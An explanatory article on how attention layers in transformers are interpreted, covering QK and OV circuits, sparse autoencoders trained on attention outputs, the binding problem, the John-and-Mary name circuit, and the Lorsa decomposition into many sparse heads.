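# Explaining attention in language models through pairs of query and key features

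## What does an attention layer do, and what is there to explain?

Attention layers carry information from one place in a text to another. Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most of a transformer processes each token position separately. Only the attention layers let an earlier word affect what happens at a later one, so a model needs them to answer a question about a document or repeat a name from two pages back.

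Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks, want to break attention layers into parts that people can understand. It is easy to see which earlier tokens a layer draws on, but much harder to explain why it draws on those and not others. A growing body of work tries to explain this with pairs of features, each matching one property of the token that receives information with one property of the token that supplies it.

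### One attention head, step by step

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer takes in these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there for later layers to use unless some layer removes it. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at a single position, alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions.

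An attention layer contains several heads, which run side by side. Each head has four matrices that training has set: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The destination token is the token that attends, and the source token is the one it attends to. Write x_d and x_s for their residual stream vectors. The head computes a query at the destination and a key at the source:

q_d = W_Q x_d and k_s = W_K x_s

Queries and keys are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream of a large model can run to tens of thousands. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

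score(d, s) = q_d · k_s = x_dᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s

The head computes a score for every source token up to and including the destination itself. Later tokens are out of bounds, because the model has to predict them. A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. With n for the length of the query vector, the weight on source token s is

A(d, s) = exp(score(d, s) / √n) ÷ the sum of exp(score(d, u) / √n) over all allowed source tokens u

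These weights are the attention pattern. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights. If one source token's scaled score is one point higher than another's, it gets about 2.7 times the weight, and if it is five points higher, about 150 times. A token can therefore receive most of the attention because its score is high or because the other tokens' scores are low. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this as a limit of its method, which explains scores one at a time.

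To copy information between tokens, the head computes a value at each source token, v_s = W_V x_s, and averages the values using the attention pattern as weights. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination token. All heads in a layer do this independently, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs.

The formulas are slightly simplified. Most models rescale the residual stream before each layer. Many also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

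### Where to attend and what to copy

An attention head does two separate computations. W_Q and W_K determine how much weight each source token gets, and W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from that token. Elhage and colleagues call the first the QK circuit, with combined matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, and the second the OV circuit, with combined matrix W_O W_V.

They justify the split with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once, record every head's attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, or "frozen". In a transformer that has only attention layers, the second run is then a linear function of the input tokens, which makes it relatively easy to analyse. The remaining difficulty is explaining why the heads attend where they do in the recorded patterns.

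The split also causes some odd errors. Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer models in which a head at the word "in" or "at" could attend back to "keep" and raise the probability of a fitting next word. If one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit compares "keep" with "in" or "at", and the OV circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit involves all three words, so the head can't represent which ending belongs to which preposition.

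Deeper models can do more because queries and keys come from the residual stream, not directly from the words. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model completes with "Sally". At "Sally", an early head can add information to the residual stream that the previous token was "Aunt". A later head, at the second "Aunt", can then have a query that matches this information. Elhage and colleagues found heads like the later one, which they named induction heads, in models with only two layers.

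The QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, also has a low rank because queries and keys are much shorter than the residual stream. The head's scores therefore depend on a limited number of independent pairs of query and key directions, at most 64 for a head whose queries have 64 numbers. In principle, someone could list these pairs, but they might not mean anything to a person.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

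Explaining why a query matches a key requires a description of what the two residual stream vectors contain, and their individual entries do not provide one. MLP neurons pose a similar problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and use the same word for an attention head with several unrelated behaviours. They prefer to work with features, which are directions in activation space (the space of the vectors that a network computes as it runs) that are active on few inputs and that people can describe, for instance as "text in Korean".

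One hypothesis for why features don't line up with neurons is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more at nearly right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere: when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is small if few features are active at any moment.

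Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a network small enough to check by eye, which they trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored more when they were rarely active, using directions that were not all at right angles. It stored extra features only when it ended in a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and so filters out small amounts of interference. A linear network kept only the most important features, even when features were rarely active.

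A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition after the fact. It is a separate small network, trained on activations collected from the model. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations f, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = b + W_d f

Here b and b_e are learned offsets. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty encourages the SAE to reconstruct each x from a handful of features out of thousands. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is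 most active.

Such dictionaries give an approximate account, because the reconstruction always leaves out something that no feature covers. A feature's label can also suggest that the feature is active in more cases than it is. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) collected twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". Its dictionary, which came from a relative of the SAE, had many features that one would label "say 'during'", but none of them was active on all twelve.

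Bricken and colleagues mention that the technique could also be applied outside MLPs, to the residual stream, the keys and queries of attention heads, and the heads' outputs. Heads may have their own superposition problem, in which several heads share one attentional behaviour. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes early attempts to study this hypothesis, called attention superposition.

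### The jam and the two boxes

The correct answer to the prompt "The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z. Which box is the jam in?" is Z. If the hat is in box Z and the jam is in box O instead, the answer is O. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, test language models on longer prompts of this kind, with nine objects and nine boxes.

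Both prompts contain the same words. Both mention a hat, some jam, two boxes and the letters O and Z, and ask about the jam. A list of the features present anywhere in the prompt is therefore the same for both, although the right answers differ.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a network that represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector. A duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck then get the same representation, because the order of addition doesn't matter. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision models, separates a scene's feature code, which records the features that occur in it, from its object code, which records the combinations of features that occur. The object code determines the feature code, but not the reverse. The two box prompts have the same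 feature code but different object codes.

The feature list lacks binding, the model's record of which item goes with which role or partner. A role is the place that an item fills in some structure. In the experiments in *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), each entity has a role, such as "person" or "food", and entities that share a clause form a group. The box prompts have two roles, the thing stored and the box that holds it. Swapping the boxes leaves every word in its role and changes only the groups, from hat with O and jam with Z to hat with Z and jam with O. So one has to learn which item box Z holds, as well as that "Z" names a box.

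The model has to form this record while it processes the prompt. Its weights can store the capital of France, because that fact held throughout training, but they cannot store where this particular jam is. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, conclude that the binding must be in the activations.

A richer dictionary could make the two lists differ by having one feature for "jam in box Z" and another for "jam in box O". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider this approach for number sequences, where a bare set of digits cannot distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They object that it takes an enormous number of features and does not capture how the features relate to one another. With a thousand household objects and 26 letters, the dictionary would already need 26,000 features, and it would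 treat "jam in box Z" and "jam in box O" as having nothing in common.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so the fair way to compare two prompts is to compare their lists of features token by token. Suppose an early head has copied information about the jam to the token "Z". The vector at "Z" then contains information about jam in the original prompt and about a hat in the swapped prompt, so the lists differ at that token. But the difference may be hard to interpret, because the head multiplies the jam vector by its OV matrix, and the result may point in a quite different direction from the jam vector at the word "jam". Wattenberg and Viégas argue that an SAE trained on such activations would find two separate features for one concept, which they call echo features. The dictionary alone would not show that both features concern jam, or that one of them means "the thing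 in this box". Their argument is about an idealised network, and they leave open how far real networks behave this way.

### What was moved, from which token, and why from that token?

Suppose a model answers the original prompt correctly, and one head, at the last token of the question, puts nearly all its attention weight on "Z". A full explanation of this head must cover what information it moved, which token it moved it from, and why it was that token and not "O".

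The attention pattern shows where the head moved information from, but not what information it moved, because W_V and W_O play no part in computing the pattern. If both matrices were set to zero, the head would attend to "Z" exactly as before but move nothing. With its actual matrices, it might copy the identity of the letter, or only the fact that the token names a box. Finding out requires examining the OV circuit or the head's output.

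The pattern also doesn't explain why the head attends to "Z". The head might favour the last box letter. It might match boxes to objects by order, pairing the second box with the second object. Or it might attend to the box letter that carries information about jam. All three rules put the weight on "Z" here, and on "O" when the boxes trade letters, because the jam sentence still comes second. If the jam sentence moves to the front, the last-letter rule picks the hat's box instead. The other two rules still agree, and always will in prompts of this form, because the jam and its box have the same place in the order. To tell them apart, we have to examine the query and key or run an experiment that alters them.

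Even so, people have long read attention patterns as explanations. According to Lee and colleagues, Jain and Wallace argued against the practice in 2019 after finding only a weak correlation between attention weights and the importance of the inputs, while others have defended it under certain conditions. Lee and colleagues start from the question "why did the model attend to this token?" They object that an attention score, being a single number, conceals how the two tokens interact.

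An analysis can identify both what information moved and where it came from, but still miss the important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues draw graphs of how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another and, eventually, the answer. They freeze the attention patterns to keep these influences linear. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that features for "Sally" at the earlier "Sally" token led the model to say "Sally". This is true but nearly useless, because it omits the interesting fact that this token followed "Aunt". The model uses that fact in the QK circuit, which the graph leaves out because the attention patterns are frozen.

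They met the same gap with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B but did not show how the model had picked it over the other two. They manually found three features that were active on correct answers and showed through interventions that these mattered. They conjectured that the model might copy the letter B onto the tokens of "1945" and then attend to the correct answer. For some paths in the graph, it might instead tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and go straight to the letter. A graph with frozen attention patterns cannot distinguish these two accounts of binding.

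## What do sparse autoencoders on attention outputs reveal?

An attention layer's output contains whatever the layer has just moved to a token, so it is a natural place to train an SAE. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trains SAEs on these outputs in three language models, the largest with two billion parameters. The SAEs represent a layer's output and leave the layer in place, whereas Lorsa, a later method, replaces the layer with thousands of simple heads.

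### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

For destination token d, write z_j for head j's average of the source tokens' values, weighted by its attention pattern:

z_j = the sum over source tokens s of A_j(d, s) v_{j,s}

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head's vector z_j has 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues concatenated the 12 vectors in a layer into one vector of 768 numbers, z_cat, and trained the SAE to reconstruct it.

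They trained one SAE on all of a layer's heads together because, if attention superposition is real, one feature may be a combination of several heads' outputs, which an SAE trained on a single head could not represent. They used z_cat rather than the layer's final output, which is z_cat multiplied by W_O. Because that multiplication is linear, they expected to find the same features before and after it, but in z_cat every number still belongs to a known head.

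Each feature's direction in the dictionary, d_i, therefore splits into one slice per head. The length of a slice gives a rough measure of how strongly that head writes the feature:

share of head k in feature i = |d_{i,k}| ÷ the sum of |d_{i,j}| over all heads j

This share depends only on the SAE's weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

### Splitting a feature over heads and source tokens

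To find out what activated a feature in a particular text, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution. The SAE's encoder computes a feature's activation from the dot product of z_cat with a vector w_i, which also splits into one slice per head. Substituting the formula for z_j gives

activation of feature i at d = the sum over heads j and source tokens s of A_j(d, s) × (w_{i,j} · v_{j,s}), plus a constant

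Each term belongs to one head and one source token. If the feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing, so the terms and the constant sum exactly to the activation.

Suppose a text contains "blackboard" and later "black" again. At the second "black", a head gives "board" an attention weight of 0.8 and the first "black" a weight of 0.2. If the dot product with the head's slice of w_i is 5 for the value at "board" and 0.5 for the value at the first "black", then "board" contributes 4 to the activation and the first "black" contributes 0.1.

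We can treat these numbers as the effects of the two tokens only if we hold the attention pattern fixed. The weights depend on the query and on all the keys. If we changed the residual stream at "board", its key would change too, and softmax would redistribute the weight over every token, changing all the terms. With the pattern frozen, a change to the value at "board" alters only the "board" terms, by an amount we can calculate in advance. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns in their graphs for the same reason. Like those graphs, the sum does not explain the attention weights, so it does not show where the 0.8 comes from.

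### What the dictionaries contained

Kissane and colleagues trained each SAE overnight on a single graphics processor. In the table below, GELU-2L is a two-layer research model and Gemma 2B is a first-generation open model from Google. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers | Features in each dictionary | Active at a time (average) | Loss recovered | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
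| GELU-2L | 1 | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 small | all 12 | 24,576 (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97% |
| Gemma 2B | 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

"Loss recovered" measures how much less a model's prediction loss rises when a layer's attention output is replaced with the SAE's reconstruction than when it is set to zero. At 80% recovered, the reconstruction raises the loss by a fifth as much as zeroing does. Kissane and colleagues concede that zeroing may be too harsh a baseline, which would make the SAE look better than it is, and they advise others to report the raw losses too.

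The last column is based on 30 random features per dictionary. Two of the researchers worked together to judge them, counting a feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern in the texts that activated it. With so few features, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma 2B runs from 47% to 83%.

The percentages also leave out dead features, which never activated in 100,000 inputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* traces much of this problem to overlap between the heads' outputs, which leaves a layer's output effectively occupying only about 60% of the available dimensions. An SAE's features start out in random directions, which fit this smaller space badly.

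Three kinds of feature appeared in every model. One kind, the induction feature, is active when a particular token is due to be repeated. In GELU-2L, the induction feature for "board" is active on a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text. Direct feature attribution traces its activation almost entirely to a single induction head and to earlier "board" tokens. That head accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. When Kissane and colleagues removed the feature, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from positions where "board" was the correct next token.

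Local context features are active for a short stretch of text, and one of them is active inside questions that begin with "Which". It draws on "Which" tokens through at least three heads and makes a question mark more likely. The researchers had joined the heads together to find features like this one, although they do not claim that it proves attention superposition. High-level context features can stay active for a whole text, such as one about pets, and a single head can produce them by attending to earlier words like "dog" and "canine".

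The induction features show a weakness of describing attention through its outputs. Kissane and colleagues found 586 candidates in GELU-2L that came mainly from the same head, and 450 of them passed a test of induction behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 features in a control group. An induction head follows one rule, finding the earlier copy of the current token and repeating what came next. The SAE splits this rule into hundreds of features, such as one for "board" and one for a dash, none of which describes the whole rule. With some 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a complete list would need an extremely large SAE.

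*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, describes further families of features in GPT-2 small. Successor features raise the probability of "17" after "15, 16". Name mover features predict a name from earlier in the text, and suppression features make a word less likely to be repeated. Duplicate token features are active on repeated tokens, much like induction features, but attribution shows that they draw on the earlier copy of the token, while induction features draw on the token after that copy. One feature completed "two and a" with "half", which surprised the researchers because they would have expected an MLP to do this. Most of the other families matched behaviours that people had already found in attention heads. The team found this encouraging but admitted that they had probably overrepresented familiar families because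 they knew what to look for.

### The 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Krzyzanowski then used the dictionaries to inspect every head in GPT-2 small. For each head, he took the ten features to which it contributed the largest share and looked for a common theme. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly wrote features for single tokens and pairs of tokens. Heads in the middle layers wrote more abstract features, such as phrases that give a reason, and heads in the last layer wrote mostly grammatical features.

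Only 14 heads had ten closely related features. One of them, head 8.1 (head 1 in layer 8), seems to copy prepositions from earlier in the text. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. The figure would be 85% without the eight heads that have only one or two features that don't fit with the rest. It could also be higher, because a head's less prominent jobs may not appear among its ten sampled features. To check one case without SAEs, the researchers disabled each head in layer 10 in turn. Head 10.2 mattered most both for copying digits and for completing web addresses, two tasks with little in common.

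The survey also helped explain why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 were active where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, while those of head 5.5 were active with only one matching token. Kissane and colleagues tested this difference on random repeated tokens by measuring each head's attention to the token that induction would pick. For head 5.1, attention rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches, while for head 5.5 it was already at 0.7 with one.

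They then took real passages with a longer match and replaced one of the matching tokens, so that only one was left. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The two heads differ in when they attend, which the QK circuit determines. The SAE features suggested this difference, but direct measurements of attention were needed to establish it.

### Larger dictionaries, and one encoder per head

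Public SAE dictionaries soon became available for models larger than GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer output of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also challenged the design itself in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions. CLIP can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the picture, and they wanted to find the heads that read such text. They gave each head its own encoder, so that every feature belongs to one head, and trained a single decoder to predict the layer's output from all the heads' features.

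They compared separate encoders for each head with a single encoder for all heads, as Kissane and colleagues had used, at the same dictionary size. The single encoder was more accurate, leaving 7% to 9% of the variance unexplained on the smallest CLIP model, against 9% to 12% for separate encoders. But its features could not be clearly attributed to individual heads. On average, the head that contributed most to a feature accounted for only 10% to 14% of it, compared with 6% to 8% expected by chance.

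This is a reason for caution about the GPT-2 survey, since ranking features by a head's share always returns ten features, even if the head contributes little to each. It does not overturn the survey, because CLIP's vision layers may differ from a language model's, and the survey did recover heads whose functions other researchers had already established. The separate encoders also have a drawback, since they exclude by design any feature that several heads compute jointly.

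Liu and colleagues also relax the assumption of a fixed attention pattern a little. Let g_s be the amount that source token s would contribute to a feature if it had all the attention, and b the feature's actual activation from that head, which is the weighted average of the g_s. Raising the attention score of token s slightly changes b at the rate

A(d, s) × (g_s − b)

The rate is positive if the token offers more of the feature than the average does. We can use it to predict what would happen if the head attended more to a token, but not to explain why the head attends to that token as much as it does.

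### John, Mary and the word "and"

The most detailed use of the 2024 dictionaries concerns sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave some milk to". GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already worked out the main steps by studying heads, and Kissane and colleagues summarise their account as follows:

1. At the second "John", early heads detect that the name is a repeat. They write this to the residual stream, along with some signal about where the first "John" was.
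2. Heads in the middle layers, called S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", the repeated name), copy this information to the last token.
3. There it changes the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" into the prediction.

Wang and colleagues did not know what the positional signal in the first step was. It might have been the absolute position of the first "John" or the distance between the two occurrences of the name.

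Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, which contains induction heads. They replaced the layer's output with its SAE features plus the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which leaves the output unchanged. Then they removed one feature at a time and measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" in at least one prompt, but only three made a notable difference. All three are active on repeated tokens. Two of them are active only when the earlier copy came before "and", and they matter when the sentence begins "John and Mary". The third is active only when the earlier copy came after "and", and it matters when the sentence begins "Mary and John". So the signal seemed to be whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and".

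They tested this without the SAEs, by taking the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" from a different prompt and inserting them into the original run. The other prompt had different names, filler text at the start and more filler between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where zeroing these outputs counts as 0%. When the other prompt differed only in replacing "and" with "alongside", the model kept 43%. This also counts against the explanation that the signal marks whether a name comes first or second in the sentence, because "alongside" leaves that order unchanged.

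The researchers' inference that only the side of "and" determines the signal may be a little too strong. The share of the signal that survived depended on the replacement word, from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", so the model may respond more generally to two names being joined. Some of the surviving signal could also come from the name being repeated, which none of these replacements changes.

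Here the method does find something close to binding. The model marks the repeated name by its place in a structure, which helps it pick the other name. But the SAEs could not explain the whole process feature by feature, because only the reconstructions for layers 1 to 6 preserved the model's behaviour on these sentences. Those for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 distorted it, and layers 7 to 11 contain the S-inhibition and name mover heads. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the late layers rely on features for individual names, which are too rare for an SAE of this size to learn.

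### Tracing features back through the layers

Direct feature attribution ends at a source token, but one can ask in turn where the information at that token came from. Recursive direct feature attribution repeats the procedure:

1. Choose an active feature at the destination token and split its activation over the source tokens.
2. At the most important source token, use a second SAE, trained on the residual stream, to split the contribution over the features present there. This step also freezes the rescaling that the model applies before each layer.
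3. Split each of those features over the earlier layers that wrote to the residual stream.
4. Where the writer is an attention layer, break its output into features with that layer's SAE, and start again from one of them.

The trace stops at MLPs, because they are not linear and freezing the attention patterns does not help with them.

The researchers applied it to the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", which the model should continue with "he". A layer 10 feature at the last token draws mainly on "is" rather than "Dave". One of the residual stream features at "is" comes partly from attention in layer 2, where the SAE has a feature for tokens that follow "Dave". So the model apparently passes information about the name through "is" to the last token. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the largest single contribution at "is" was the part that the residual stream SAE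 failed to reconstruct, and the largest contribution to the feature they followed came from an MLP, where the trace ends.

These methods show in detail what a head moved and from which token. They do not explain why the head attended to that token, and Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuits among the things they leave unexplained. Tracing features backwards arguably recovers part of the reason. In the example about Dave, it shows that "is" carried information about Dave, which is a plausible reason for the last token to attend to it.

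This works only when the head copies the same information that attracted its attention, which it often doesn't. In the prompt about Aunt Sally, a trace would miss "Aunt", as the attribution graph did, because the word affected the key but contributed nothing to the value. Likewise, if a head copies only the letter from the box that holds the jam, the trace leads to the letter Z but not to the jam.

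Kissane and colleagues overcame this obstacle in one case, the sentences about John and Mary. They took the features that layer 5 writes at the second "John", followed them through one S-inhibition head (8.6) into the query of one name mover head (9.9), and multiplied them with the residual stream features on the key side. This gave a table of how much each feature pair adds to or subtracts from the attention score. For the second name in the sentence, a few pairs dominated. If the sentence begins "John and Mary", the query contains "repeat of a name that came before 'and'", the key at "Mary" contains "name after 'and'", and the match raises the score. If it begins "Mary and John", the query contains "repeat of a name that came after 'and'", and the match with the same key feature, now at "John", lowers the score. So the S-inhibition head sometimes steers attention towards the right name,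 as well as away from the repeated one as its label suggests.

Eight such pairs explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts, while the entries involving a reconstruction error explained about 15%. The scores cover only one path into the query of one head.

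## Can an attention layer be replaced by thousands of simple, rarely active heads?

Kissane and colleagues could work out feature pairs for name mover head 9.9 because earlier research had shown what it does in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Few heads have been described this way. If a head is polysemantic, an explanation of its scores covers a mixture of behaviours, and if it shares a behaviour with other heads, the explanation covers only part of that behaviour.

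One approach is to train a new attention layer that imitates the original using thousands of much simpler heads. Only a few heads are active at each token, and each can move only one kind of information. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, built such layers for two language models and called the design Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa.

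### Do heads really share behaviours?

According to the hypothesis of attention superposition, a layer has more attentional behaviours than heads and implements them by combining heads. Suppose one head puts half its weight on "Which" and half on a comma, while another puts all its weight on the comma. The second head might write the same information as the first along some direction of the residual stream, but with half the strength and the opposite sign. The comma's contributions then cancel, so this direction receives information only from "Which", although neither head attends only to "Which". Along other directions, the same two heads can implement other behaviours.

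Small artificial models can work this way. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), the researchers who proposed the idea in 2023 thought they had found a toy example, but later decided it didn't quite qualify. In 2024 Jermyn and others on Anthropic's interpretability team constructed a case in which two heads together carry out five known behaviours. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small transformers that learned to solve several regression problems at once from examples in the prompt. A separate pair of heads handled each problem when two heads were available per problem, but when there were three heads for two problems, all three contributed to both.

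Whether superposition also occurs in real language models is disputed. He et al. argue that it does, starting with polysemantic heads. Successor heads, for instance, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms. They add that attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads failed. This figure comes from Krzyzanowski's survey and doesn't fit the argument well, because he concluded that these heads have several behaviours, not that they couldn't be interpreted.

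*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting attention heads, objects that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. An MLP neuron writes to a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write each behaviour to a different direction, and later layers can distinguish the behaviours from that head alone.

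SAE features that several heads write together are better evidence. In GELU-2L, three heads each explain more than 10% of the variance in the activation of the feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Even so, each head may be doing something that a person could recognise without looking at the others.

Luger and colleagues would count as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are examined together. Another example would be a behaviour spread across the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to have a different, clear role when it is strongly active. They suspect that such cases exist, but in May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model. Heads that cooperate to decide where to break a line of text do not qualify, because each of them makes sense on its own.

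He and colleagues instead estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M, a small open research model, contributes to each Lorsa head in the same layer. They then counted how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of a Lorsa head. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, a quarter needed two, and the remaining quarter needed three or more. They summarise the result as about 25% of units spread over several heads, which matches these counts only if "several" means at least three.

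Either figure would be strong evidence if each Lorsa head were a true unit of the model's computation. But a Lorsa head that wrongly merged two behaviours from two different heads would also count as spread out, so the estimate depends on how accurate the decomposition is.

### How a Lorsa layer works

A Lorsa layer takes the same residual stream vectors as the original attention layer and tries to predict its output. It goes through these steps at each destination token d:

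1. Each Lorsa head h computes an attention pattern A_h(d, s) from queries and keys, with a softmax, as an ordinary head does.
2. At every source token s, the head computes its value, which is a single number: v_h(s) = w_v · x_s.
3. It averages the values using the attention pattern as weights. The result is its activation, z_h(d) = the sum over s of A_h(d, s) v_h(s).
4. The layer keeps only the K heads with the largest activations.
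5. Each of these heads adds z_h(d) times a fixed vector w_o to the output.

Training minimizes the mean squared difference between this output and the original layer's. It needs no separate sparsity penalty because step 4 already limits the number of active heads.

Each head can therefore read from only one direction of the residual stream and write to only one. He and colleagues chose this on the hypothesis that a feature corresponds to a single direction. The vectors w_o form a dictionary for the layer's output, like the columns of an SAE's decoder, and the activations z correspond to feature activations. Unlike an SAE, which receives the vector it has to reconstruct, Lorsa has to compute that vector from earlier tokens.

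Ideally, queries and keys would also be one-dimensional, so that a head would look for one property at the destination and one at the source. When He and colleagues tried to shrink them, accuracy dropped sharply once queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. They suspect that matching requires many dimensions. An induction head, for example, has to recognise any previous token, so it needs many features on the key side.

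Full-sized queries and keys require many parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, a residual stream vector has 4,096 numbers and a query has 128. A Lorsa head with its own query and key matrices would need 256 × 4,096 parameters for those matrices and 2 × 4,096 for its value and output vectors. About 32,000 such heads would need roughly 35 billion parameters for a single layer, about four times as many as the whole model has. So He and colleagues let every 128 heads share one pair of query and key matrices, which reduces the number of parameters to 4 × 4,096 per head.

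| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Separate QK circuits | Active Lorsa heads per token | Parameters, original layer | Parameters, Lorsa layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 | 2.25 million | 18 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 | 64 million | 512 million |

A Lorsa layer was trained for every layer of both models, using 800 million tokens per model. More heads are active at each token than in the original attention layer (128 instead of 32 in Llama), but each active head contributes one number instead of 128.

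He et al. acknowledge that a group of Lorsa heads with a common QK circuit closely resembles an ordinary head whose output dimensions are rarely active, so Lorsa might only be relabeling the original heads. To check, they trained one version with the original model's query and key weights held fixed. It left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.2% when training could adjust these weights and 11.3% when the weights started from random values. They infer that Lorsa learns something that the original QK weights do not contain. But the difference is only about one percentage point, so most of Lorsa's accuracy does not depend on new QK circuits.

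### Copying "you" and adding 36 to 62

To find the heads that matter for a task, He and colleagues remove one Lorsa head's output at a time and measure the effect on the model's answer. Many of the heads they found were narrower versions of known ones, such as a successor head that attends to the previous number and predicts the next. Others only attend to the first token of the text, as ordinary heads often do. In the version of the paper presented at the ICLR conference, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a type they had not seen before, subtoken induction heads, which work on the characters inside tokens rather than on whole tokens.

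One head in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". If a text contains "thank you" and later "thank", the head attends from the second "thank" to the earlier "you" and raises the probability of "you". Its query depends mainly on features for the current token, such as "thank", "with" or "do". Its key depends on a feature for "you" and on features that indicate that the previous token is one of these words.

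Two original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to this Lorsa head. It illustrates well what He and colleagues mean by a unit spread over heads, but it is not the example Luger and colleagues are looking for, because both original heads already perform induction on their own.

The most striking case is arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token of "36+62=", six Lorsa heads fetch the two numbers, three for each. Each one is active for a rough class of numbers:

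| Number | Heads active for | Only number that fits all three |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 to 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | 38 to 63; 55 to 99; last digit 2 | 62 |

The three heads together identify the number 36, though none does so alone. He et al. note that others had found similar collections of rough rules among the MLP neurons that do arithmetic.

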